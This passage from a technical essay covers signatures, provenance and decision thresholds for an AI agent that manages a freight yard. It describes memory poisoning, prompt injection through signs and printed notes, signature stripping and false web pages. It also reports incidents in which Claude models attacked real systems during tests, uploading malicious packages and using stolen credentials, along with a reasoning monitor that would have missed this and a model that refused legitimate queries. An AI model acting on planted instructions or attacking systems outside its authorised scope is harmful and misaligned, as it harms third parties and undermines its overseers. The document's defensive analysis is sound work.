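label(c) = max label(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here τ is a threshold that the owner sets. The system can give a weight of 1 to every entry the agent has just retrieved, which takes little compute but marks too many notes as risky. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate the weights. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the system checks the labels of the memories that led to it and can refuse the action.

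Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with signatures alone in a simulation of three scripted attacks on an agent's memory. Signatures alone stopped one attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. In one attack that signatures failed to stop, the agent summarised an external document and signed the summary itself, so the signature was genuine. In a test with a real model, gpt-5.3-codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

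They also prove that a risky label persists through any number of summaries if every weight exceeds τ, but they don't prove that the weights are right. If the second model assigns 0.9 to the first link and gives each later link 30% less than the one before, the fifth gets 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the label disappears there, and an entry without a strong parent counts as "trusted" by default. When the researchers left a parent out of the record, the harmful action went through. A stricter setting prevents this by refusing sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but it also blocked one of four legitimate tasks. The yard would do better to label such entries "unknown" and ask for a new report.

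Authenticated context, from Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, protects the history that an agent works from. Each history belongs to one user or agent, and nobody else can update it. Sequence numbers prevent an attacker from reusing an old request. Every update also extends a chain of hashes:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, σ is the signature on the request that authorised the update, and ‖ means joining the pieces. If someone alters an earlier result, the later hashes no longer match. The owner can also make one step depend on signed proof that another has finished. The yard could use this to stop the agent from sending a truck until the code has re-checked the gate report.

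The chain protects the content and order of the history but, like a signature, doesn't show that the history is true. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system enforces whatever policies the owner writes, even incomplete or mistaken ones. They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but withheld the full details of the evaluation. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends, so the figure deserves little weight until others test the system.

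For the yard, MemLineage is the better starting point because it records which reports a note came from, whereas the hash chain records only the order in which results arrived. Authenticated context would add the required re-check. But neither design establishes that a note agrees with its sources. If the model misreads "closed" as "open", its note can still have the right parents, a valid signature and a proper place in the chain. Before a truck leaves, the code should therefore check the note against the latest gate reports and stop the truck if they contradict it.

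## Preventing a trusted channel from being used to steer the agent

An agent that keeps careful records will store a false signed report as faithfully as a true one. If someone sends even one false report through the gate camera's channel, the agent will store it with a high likelihood ratio and act on it.

Young and colleagues describe a similar paradox in software that detects AI-generated media. The better a detector performs, the more people rely on it, so the failures of the most trusted detectors do the most harm. The same is true of signatures. In the gate example, a false signed report that the gate is open raises the agent's belief from 10% to 88%, while a false unsigned report raises it only to 35%. If the agent sends trucks once its belief reaches 80%, one false signed report is enough, but a forger using unsigned texts would need three that seem independent.

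Signed reports are still false far less often than unsigned ones, so this is no reason to trust them less on average. But a thief can succeed with a single false signed report if it arrives on the day a valuable load is due.

### What criminals pay for a signature

The prices criminals pay for software signatures give an idea of what a trusted channel is worth. Windows and antivirus programs are less likely to block a program with a valid signature. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that sold such signatures to other criminals. The group probably used stolen identities to obtain genuine certificates from Microsoft's signing service. Customers paid between $5,000 and $9,000 to have their malware signed, and those who paid more moved up the queue. For comparison, Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) mentions another criminal service that rented out infrastructure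 for as little as $24 a month.

Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, but the group created more than a thousand of them. Microsoft revoked the certificates and seized the group's website in May 2026. The group then tried to move its customers to another signing service. These signatures were for programs rather than reports about the world, but a thief at the freight yard would buy a signature for much the same reason, to get past an automatic check.

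### True evidence from an interested party

A supplier can also steer an agent without sending anything false, by choosing which true evidence it sees. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much influence this gives the supplier, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He can choose the tests and witnesses, but he must by law report the full result truthfully.

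Without an investigation the judge would always acquit, and with a perfect test she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones:

P(positive) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | positive) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

A positive result brings the judge exactly to her threshold, where by assumption she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those she convicts are innocent, even though she reasons correctly and knows how and why the prosecutor designed the test. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, but they would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor gains from the investigation.

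The same can happen at the yard even when every signature is valid. Suppose a haulier owns the road camera and earns money whenever the agent sends a truck his way. He doesn't fake or stage any pictures, but he points the camera at a stretch that is always empty when the road is open and is also empty three times out of seven when something blocks the road further on.

There is a limit to what he can achieve. If the agent knows how he chose the view, its beliefs must average out to its starting probability μ. If it acts only when its belief reaches a higher threshold t, then

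P(agent acts) ≤ μ / t

For the judge, the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. An agent that required 90% certainty would act at most a third of the time. But the limit fails if the agent misunderstands the evidence. If it assumed that the camera showed an empty road only 5% of the time when the road was blocked, one picture would make it 90% sure the road was clear when it should be 50% sure.

The haulier can also do something that the law forbids the prosecutor to do, which is to withhold results. Suppose a gate camera signs a frame every ten seconds, the agent accepts any frame from the last ten minutes, and the haulier decides which of the 60 frames to forward. The camera misreads a closed gate as open in 0.8% of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such frame is

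1 − 0.992<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.38

The haulier can therefore supply a validly signed "open" on 38% of the occasions when the gate is closed. A frame the agent picked at random would have a likelihood ratio of about 119, but one the haulier picked has a ratio of at most 2.6. The agent should name the moment it wants to see, or require every frame from the period and check the message numbers for gaps. Sending all the frames takes more bandwidth, and the haulier still decides where the camera points.

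### Making genuine pictures look fake

In a reversal attack, someone makes authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* calls these deceptions "sociotechnical provenance attacks" because they exploit how people and software interpret a label as well as how the label works.

Young and colleagues describe an attacker who opens a real photograph in an AI editing program and makes a trivial change. The program adds a watermark and signs a truthful statement that AI modified part of the picture. A checking tool that reads only the watermark may present the whole photograph as synthetic.

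A thief could steer the yard's agent if it discarded every picture with an AI label. If a guard put a photograph of a cut fence in a shared folder, the thief could replace it with a copy in which an AI tool had removed a speck of dust. The label would be accurate, but the agent would ignore the hole in the fence. The agent should distinguish generated pictures from edited ones and find out which part changed. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show the edited region and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. The agent can use the same information if the editing program recorded it and no website removed it. Otherwise it has to ask the guard for the original, which takes time.

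An attacker can cast doubt on a photograph without altering it. He uses an image generator to make a similar picture from it, then shows that a detector correctly identifies the generated picture as fake. People may then doubt the original too. The agent should therefore attach a detector's verdict to the hash of the exact file tested, never to the event the file shows.

For the opposite reversal, Young and colleagues imagine an attacker who removes the marks from an AI-generated picture, then uses a stolen certificate to sign a screen capture of it along with a claim that a camera took it. A checking tool can catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Young and colleagues also warn that anyone can change the dates in unsigned metadata to make an old disaster look current. An agent that finds a valid signature on a file should check that the signature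 covers the date before relying on that date.

### Silencing honest reports

Removing a signature is much easier than forging one. A screenshot can strip a picture's Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. If an agent ignores everything unsigned, anyone who handles an honest signed report can get it ignored by removing the signature, which doesn't require a key.

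An attacker can do more by choosing which messages keep their signatures. Suppose he controls a router between the gate camera and the agent, and he lets the signed "open" messages through but strips the signatures from the "closed" ones. Every signed message the agent receives is genuine, but an agent that relied only on those messages would conclude that the gate never closes. As with the haulier's frames, the agent can defend itself by having the camera send a numbered, signed status every minute, so that the agent can tell when one is missing. It should treat a gap as a warning about the channel and ask for the report again by another route.

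Attackers can also overload the checking service. Young and colleagues suggest that they might do this before a disinformation campaign in which timing matters. At the yard, an outage that begins minutes before a valuable load leaves is itself a reason to delay the load.

An agent that is too suspicious may reject honest sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted false pages in the search results of 13 language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attackers' product in the main test. In a separate test, the researchers asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent framework, without planting any false pages. It gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when the researchers planted false pages, it recommended an invented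 add-on every time. Someone who floods a subject with false pages can therefore benefit even when an agent believes none of them, if it starts rejecting what is genuine too.

### Text in a genuine scene

Language models that interpret pictures can read any writing in view, and they sometimes follow it as an instruction. If a thief hangs a written order on the north gate, the camera will sign an accurate picture of the gate and the order. The picture would pass a check for recapture because nobody staged the scene. The attack works only if the agent treats something it observed as a request from its owner.

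*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested such signs on models that control vehicles and drones. Simple signs often failed, so the researchers used an automated search to improve the wording and appearance. In simulation, the signs succeeded up to 95.5% of the time against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the highest success rate was above 87%. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) raises the same concern about wearable cameras that capture posters and signs.

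In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary printed notes could mislead models that plan a robot's actions. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the food. They tested each model with 20 misleading notes in various arrangements, for a total of 1,800 trials. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the result.

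Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked either. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked best, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the task's wording. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. The models had read both the operator's command and the note, and gave the note priority.

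The three models are now old, and the arm never carried out the plans, but the defences are still instructive. Telling the models to ignore text in the scene reduced successful attacks by 75% to 100%, depending on the model. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate conversation reduced them by 85% to 100%. Covering all text in the picture before the picture reached the model stopped every attack. But Samarakoon and colleagues point out that robots sometimes need to read labels. At the yard, covering the text would also hide the container numbers that help the agent check a driver's photograph.

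### Models that believed they were in a simulation

A false statement can mislead an agent even when nobody intends to deceive it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

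The model had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of it to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It interpreted the security scanners that installed its package as actors in the exercise.

The statement about internet access was not signed, but it came through the instructions that set up the task, a privileged channel that a model has good reason to trust. Evidence should still be able to override that trust. If an agent began 99.9% sure it was in a simulation, three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of reality, would be enough to lower its confidence to about 50%.

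Misplaced trust in the instructions explains only part of the behaviour. Anthropic also blames biased reasoning, recklessness and a tendency to continue whatever the model had already begun. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that they might be real but behaved much as before. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

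Anthropic found that a reminder of which systems the task covered made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of trials when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. An owner should therefore not rely on a warning at the start of a long task, and the agent's code should enforce important limits when the agent acts. Anthropic also tested an automatic monitor that read the model's reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This is another reason why the code that approves a truck's departure from the yard should read the original gate reports, not the agent's explanation of them.

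### Limiting what one channel can do

First, the agent should never treat signed data as an instruction. A signature on a picture shows which camera took it, but the yard's owner has not authorised the camera to give orders. The agent can use a sign in the picture that reads "gate closed for repairs" as evidence that the gate is closed. If the sign instead contains an order to send truck 12, the agent should treat the order only as evidence that somebody put up the sign.

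To enforce this, the owner can have one model process the picture and return only fixed fields, such as "open", "closed" or "unclear", and a container number in the standard format. The model that plans the trucks' routes never receives the picture or any other text from it. A sign might still cause the first model to return "open" incorrectly, but it could not add a new task. However, the agent loses useful details that have no field, such as smoke behind the gate. Real commands also need their own channel, with a list of who may give which orders.

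This rule doesn't stop false evidence, which can be more effective than a hidden command. Chen and colleagues hid text in web pages where software would read it but people would not see it. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions worked in 2.3% of cases and hidden false facts in 18.2%.

The agent therefore also needs a cap on the influence of any one root. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the reports that depend on the root, then limits the result:

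L<sub>root</sub> = min(L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ, K)

Evidence in the other direction has a similar limit of 1/K. If K is 20, signed "open" reports from cameras with the same root can raise the agent's belief from 10% to at most 69%, however many there are. One independent unsigned report with a ratio of 4.75 would then raise it to 91%.

The cap must apply to the root, not to the name on each report. When Chen and colleagues repeated a single false source, Gemini 3 Flash was no more likely to endorse its claim. When they added sources that appeared to be separate, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. If each name had its own cap of 20, three invented names could contribute a combined ratio of 8,000. All sources of unknown origin should therefore share one cap.

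A cap makes the agent underweight good evidence when nobody has a reason to attack. In that case, only the 0.8% chance of sensor error remains, so a single signed report should carry a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.008, or about 119. The owner can set the cap K higher for routine trips and lower for valuable loads.

### The attacker's sum

For a costly act, the agent can require a second source with a different root. The effect is easiest to see from the thief's side, using invented figures. Staging a false scene at the gate costs him $500 and works 60% of the time, and the stolen load is worth $10,000. His expected profit is

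0.6 × 10,000 − 500 = 5,500

Now suppose the agent also requires a report from the latch switch. Tampering with the switch costs another $500 and works one time in ten. Both tricks have to succeed, so if their chances are independent, the thief expects

0.6 × 0.1 × 10,000 − 1,000 = −400

He now loses money on average, although neither source has become more reliable. The result depends on what he can find out before he spends the second $500.

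| What the agent requires | Chance of success | Expected spending | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 60% | $500 | $5,500 |
| Camera and switch, thief pays for both at the start | 6% | $1,000 | −$400 |
| Camera and switch, thief tries the switch first | 6% | $550 | $50 |
| Two sources that the same trick deceives | 60% | $500 | $5,500 |

In the third row, the thief stages the scene only if he already knows he controls the switch, so he usually spends just $500. This is a realistic worry if the second source is a person, because a guard accepts or refuses a bribe before the theft begins. The agent can make this harder by choosing the second source at random from several, shortly before it acts.

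Even if the thief has to pay for both tricks at the start, he breaks even on a load worth about $16,700, so a more valuable load needs a third source or a person at the gate.

Random inspections deter people with something to lose far better than they deter strangers. Suppose the agent sends someone to look at the gate before one departure in five, and the visit always exposes a staged scene. If the agent requires only the camera, the thief's expected profit falls from $5,500 to $4,300, which is still attractive. A haulier who would also lose a $25,000 contract if caught would instead expect to lose $700. Inspections also take staff time, and the agent's code must choose the departures unpredictably, or the attacker will wait for one without a visit.

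Requiring a second source also delays legitimate traffic. If the camera and the switch each recognise an open gate 95% of the time, requiring both holds up about 10 trucks in 100 instead of 5. The requirement also helps a rival who only wants to delay the yard's trucks, since he can do so by blocking either source.

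## Setting rules for action and testing them

Requiring a second source delays honest trucks as well as thieves, so the yard's owner has to decide how sure the agent must be before it acts. That depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the loss from acting on it when it is false, and H the loss from holding back when it is true. The expected loss is (1 − p)A if the agent acts and pH if it holds back. Acting is better when (1 − p)A < pH, which means

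p > A / (A + H)

If a wasted trip costs $80 and a missed slot at the gate costs $20, the agent should send a truck once it is more than 80% sure that the gate is open.

Some legal theorists derive standards of proof in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%. Günther (2026) defends a recent version of this view in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*.

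The threshold usually rises with the amount at stake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that earns 2% on a legitimate card purchase and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should approve a $100 purchase if it is at least 85% sure that the purchase is legitimate, but it needs to be 98% sure to approve a $20,000 purchase. The bank should therefore sometimes refuse a purchase that is probably legitimate.

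Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different starting points. If goods have arrived, the yard owes the money whether it pays today or next week. Wrongly holding back a payment therefore costs the yard a late fee, not the price of the goods.

Ordinary code should compare the belief with the threshold, because language models do this badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure, but the models almost never abstained. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves. Even with the correct threshold, however, all ten models were so overconfident on the hardest set of questions that they averaged below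 zero under high penalties, which is worse than never answering.

### Why irreversible acts need more than one root

A high probability can depend heavily on one guess. Suppose two signed cameras share a root of trust, and the owner assumes that the root fails in a way that deceives the agent once in 1,000 times. If the true figure is one in 20, two reports of "open" leave the agent 99% sure when it should be 67% sure. If each camera had its own root and the owner made the same mistake about both, the agent would be 99.8% sure when it should be 96% sure. The second root protects the agent against the owner's error as well as an attacker.

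An agent can correct a reversible mistake when better evidence arrives, for example by calling back a truck, but it can't undo a payment that the bank has settled. For irreversible acts, the owner should therefore require that the probability meets the threshold and that the supporting reports have at least two distinct roots.

A minimum number of roots would count the risk of a broken root twice if the owner knew that risk and had already lowered p to reflect it, but few owners have enough records to estimate it. Legal theorists have a related worry about relying on probability alone, often illustrated by a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and nobody knows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet many people think a court shouldn't convict any of them on that figure. One explanation is that the figure isn't resilient, because a single witness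 could overturn it. Critics reply that new evidence could overturn almost any verdict. A minimum number of roots avoids this difficulty because it only has to protect against one specified failure.

The agent's code should also count the roots. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages that all repeated a claim from one weak source. Seven of the models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The worst performer still wrongly presented 22 of 30 claims as established when given a map of which page cited which, but none when told that the pages shared one weak origin. The yard's code should therefore tell the model that the certificates have one root, rather than leave it to infer this from a list.

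### A $20,000 payment on delivery

People fake deliveries for money. A former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal more than $2.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash through payments for deliveries that never happened (Associated Press, *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million*, 2025). *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes another driver who sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's door.

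Suppose the yard has bought 40 crates of spare parts for $20,000, for delivery to a warehouse that another company runs. The agent has to pay when the crates arrive, and nobody can reverse the payment. On the due date it has three reports:

- a signed photo from the haulier's delivery app, showing the crates on the loading dock;
- an unsigned entry in the warehouse's log, "40 crates received, 15:10";
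- an unsigned text from the driver, who writes that the warehouse was closed and he will try again tomorrow.

All the figures in this example are invented. The supplier delivers on the due date 80% of the time, so the starting odds are 4. If the agent pays for missing crates, the yard loses the full $20,000. If it fails to pay for crates that have arrived, the yard loses $2,000 in late fees and a lost discount. The three sources make their mistakes independently, with these probabilities:

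| Report | If delivered | If not delivered | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed photo of the crates | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Log entry, "received" | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Driver's text, "not delivered" | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The chance of a false photo is higher than the 0.014 used for the gate camera because $20,000 is worth some effort to a forger. The log is less reliable because clerks sometimes record goods before anyone has unloaded them. The driver could be confusing this load with another, but he has little reason to invent a failed delivery.

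By Bayes' rule, the odds that the crates have arrived are

4 × 45 × 6 × 0.05 = 54

which is a probability of 98%. The threshold is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. The photo and the log also have different roots, so the agent may pay despite the driver's text. With a cap of 20 on the influence of any one root, its belief would be 96%, still above the threshold. The decision also doesn't depend on the exact chance of a false photo, which would have to exceed about 11% before the agent should hold the payment.

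This depends on the log being independent of the photo. If the warehouse's software creates the entry automatically when the haulier's app reports a delivery, the log adds no evidence beyond the photo. The odds are then 9 to 1, or 90%, which is just below the threshold, and the supporting reports have only one root.

Now suppose that, before the agent pays, the authority revokes the photo's signing certificate because of a flaw like Nikon's. The agent re-scores the photo as unsigned. If an unsigned photo of the crates would appear 30% of the time when there was no delivery, its ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3.

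| Situation | Odds | Belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports as first received | 54 | 98% | May pay |
| Log copied from the haulier's app | 9 | 90% | Hold |
| Signer revoked, photo counts as unsigned | 3.6 | 78% | Hold |
| Signer revoked, evidence that someone forged this photo | 1.2 | 55% | Hold |

In the last row, the photo has a ratio of 1, like the suspect container pictures in the earlier revocation example. In both revocation cases, the crates are still more likely than not to have arrived, but a $20,000 payment is no longer worth the risk.

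### Checking, waiting or asking a person

Even at 98%, the agent may do better to check before paying. Suppose an employee of the yard can drive to the warehouse and count the crates for $80, and gives the right answer 95% of the time whether or not they are there. If the agent pays immediately, its expected loss is 1/55 of $20,000, or $364. If it sends the employee and follows the answer, two mistakes remain possible:

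holding back for crates that arrived: 54/55 × 0.05 × 2,000 ≈ $98

paying for crates that did not: 1/55 × 0.05 × 20,000 ≈ $18

Including the $80 visit, the total is $196, so the agent should send the employee. For a $200 payment with a $20 late cost, the visit would prevent only about $2.50 of expected loss, so the agent should pay without it.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this reasoning to give a general rule that a check is worth its cost only if its result could change what the agent does. As the stakes rise, an agent may go from acting without a check, to checking, to declining without a check, because even a favourable result from an imperfect check may not justify acting. After the revocation, a favourable visit would raise the agent's belief from 78% to 98.6%, which is enough for the $20,000 payment. A $200,000 payment with the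 same $2,000 late cost would need 99%, so the agent would need a better check or a second one. In a simulated test, the paper's method spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and its gate approved no harmful actions.

Before paying for a visit, the agent should try cheaper checks. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, distinguish acquiring missing evidence, transforming existing evidence, and probing a system to produce a revealing response. The agent could request the warehouse's door records, compare the 15:10 entry with the truck's position at that time, or ask a clerk to photograph the serial number on a crate that the agent picks at random. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), however, examines cases in which gathering information removes an option. For example, opening a sealed crate might end the yard's right to return it.

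Waiting costs nothing until the payment is due, so H is zero and the threshold is 100%. The agent should therefore use the time to collect evidence that will arrive anyway, such as the driver's next message. Once late fees begin, it can recalculate the threshold each day.

A person can also supply evidence, but has limited time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one human and can search for an answer, ask for it or continue with other work. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it 60% of the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The second has a 17% chance if the first fails, and the third has an 8% chance if both fail. In their model, an agent with other work may also do better to ask early, since the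 person can answer while it works. The model assumes that human answers are always correct. In practice, the agent should ask for something the person can establish, such as the number of crates on the dock. Asking whether the photo looks genuine would help little, given how badly the students in the recapture study did.

### Whether models respond to source labels

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how much a source's authority affects what a model does. In each of its 450 tasks, a model had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The researchers added one statement to each prompt and varied only whether it was labelled as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source. The two labels led to different actions in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported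 it.

The labels mostly had the intended effect. Changing the label on a competing statement from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong choice in 4.0% of cases and caused one in 1.2%. But adding a competing statement still raised the models' error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, even when it was labelled untrusted. The models did better with an explicit policy on which sources could decide which matters. Without it, their error rate was 14.9%.

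The 5.4% is not an error rate, and neither a high nor a low figure would be good in itself. A model would score zero if it ignored labels completely, or if it always followed the decisive evidence that the researchers had put in every task. The five open-weight models ranged from 0.8% to 15.0% in competing cases. The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad sources, so the figures don't show how often deployed agents make such mistakes. They also don't show how a model responds to a verified signature, because the label was only text in the prompt.

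In one task from another part of the audit, the user had authorised two bags, but an old stored preference was for four. The model Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers removed the authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. Revoking a signed report could likewise leave an agent relying on an old note that the report had outweighed.

### The gap between stated credibility and action

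A model can recognise that a false report is not credible and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices about payments, passwords and practical arrangements. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to use simulated tools to do what the notice required. Depending on the model, the models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower.

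Some of this was obedience to the user. The rate for distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27% when the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately. Many notices about schedules and locations also contained nothing a model could use to establish that they were false. Four of the five were fairly small open-weight models, so the rates may not apply to the best current agents. Still, the study gives an owner good reason not to treat a model's expressed doubt as a safeguard.

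Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when agents weren't asked for a rating first, so a test that includes that step can make an agent look safer than it is in normal use. A general warning about false notices reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also reduced legitimate ones. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, while correct actions on genuine notices fell from 89% to 48%. An owner has to measure both rates, because an agent that never pays anyone would pass a test that counted only fraud.

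### Four tests for the yard

The owner can adapt the July audit by running past cases through the whole system twice, changing only whether the signature verifies. Unlike the audit, this test has a correct answer for each case, which the owner can calculate from the ratios and the threshold. In the payment example, an invalid signature on the photo should change "pay" to "hold". For a routine truck whose other evidence is already sufficient, the decision should stay the same. The agent fails if any decision differs from the calculated one, or if the model can get an action past the code that applies the threshold.

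*Calibration by provenance class* compares the agent's beliefs with what inspections later find. The owner should do this separately for each signing root, for known unsigned sources and for unknown ones, because errors in different classes can cancel out. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 95% to every claim, but 90% of the signed claims and all of the unsigned ones are true. An equal mixture of the two would look perfectly calibrated. Among 200 claims in one class at 95%, about ten should be false. Seventeen or more would be a failure, since a well-calibrated agent would have that many less than 3% of the time. Three or fewer would suggest that the agent trusts the class too little.

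The owner must inspect a random sample of claims, because complaints reveal only some errors. Even then, calibration provides little information about rare disasters. To be reasonably confident that a root fails less than once in 1,000 reports, the owner would need to inspect about 3,000 reports without finding a failure. Even after that, an attacker could still be waiting for a more valuable load.

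*Staged-scene trials* cover some of what calibration misses. A tester holds a photograph in front of the gate camera, films a screen with a genuine phone, or photographs empty crates at the warehouse. The signatures will be valid, so the trial shows whether the agent's other checks work. The owner should mix these attempts with genuine deliveries, tell as few staff as possible and send any payments to a test account. The agent fails if it takes even one irreversible action based on a staged scene, or if it holds up more genuine deliveries than the owner agreed to accept beforehand, for example one in ten. If the agent resists all 60 staged scenes in a trial, scenes of that kind could still fool it nearly 5% of the time, and a more skilled forger might succeed more often.

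The owner can model the *revocation drill* on the tests used by companies that issue website certificates. *Ballot SC-089* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, which sets standards for these companies, requires them to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan* lists simulations, tabletop exercises and controlled test environments as ways to test the plan. Real revocations can be slow. In *Delayed revocation of TLS certificates affected by bug #1993357*, the certificate authority SHECA listed 1,391 of 6,920 affected certificates as still valid. The drill should therefore include a maker's warning that arrives before the formal revocation.

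The owner runs the drill on a copy of the system with the $20,000 payment waiting, and announces that the photo's signer is compromised. Within a set time, such as ten minutes, the agent should find every entry that depends on the signer, including unsigned summaries, lower its belief that the crates arrived from 98% to 78%, and hold the payment. It fails if it pays, misses an entry or treats the photo as proof that the crates did not arrive. The owner then repeats the drill with the revocation server blocked and no warning from the maker. This time the agent fails if it records the server's missing answer as a passed check.
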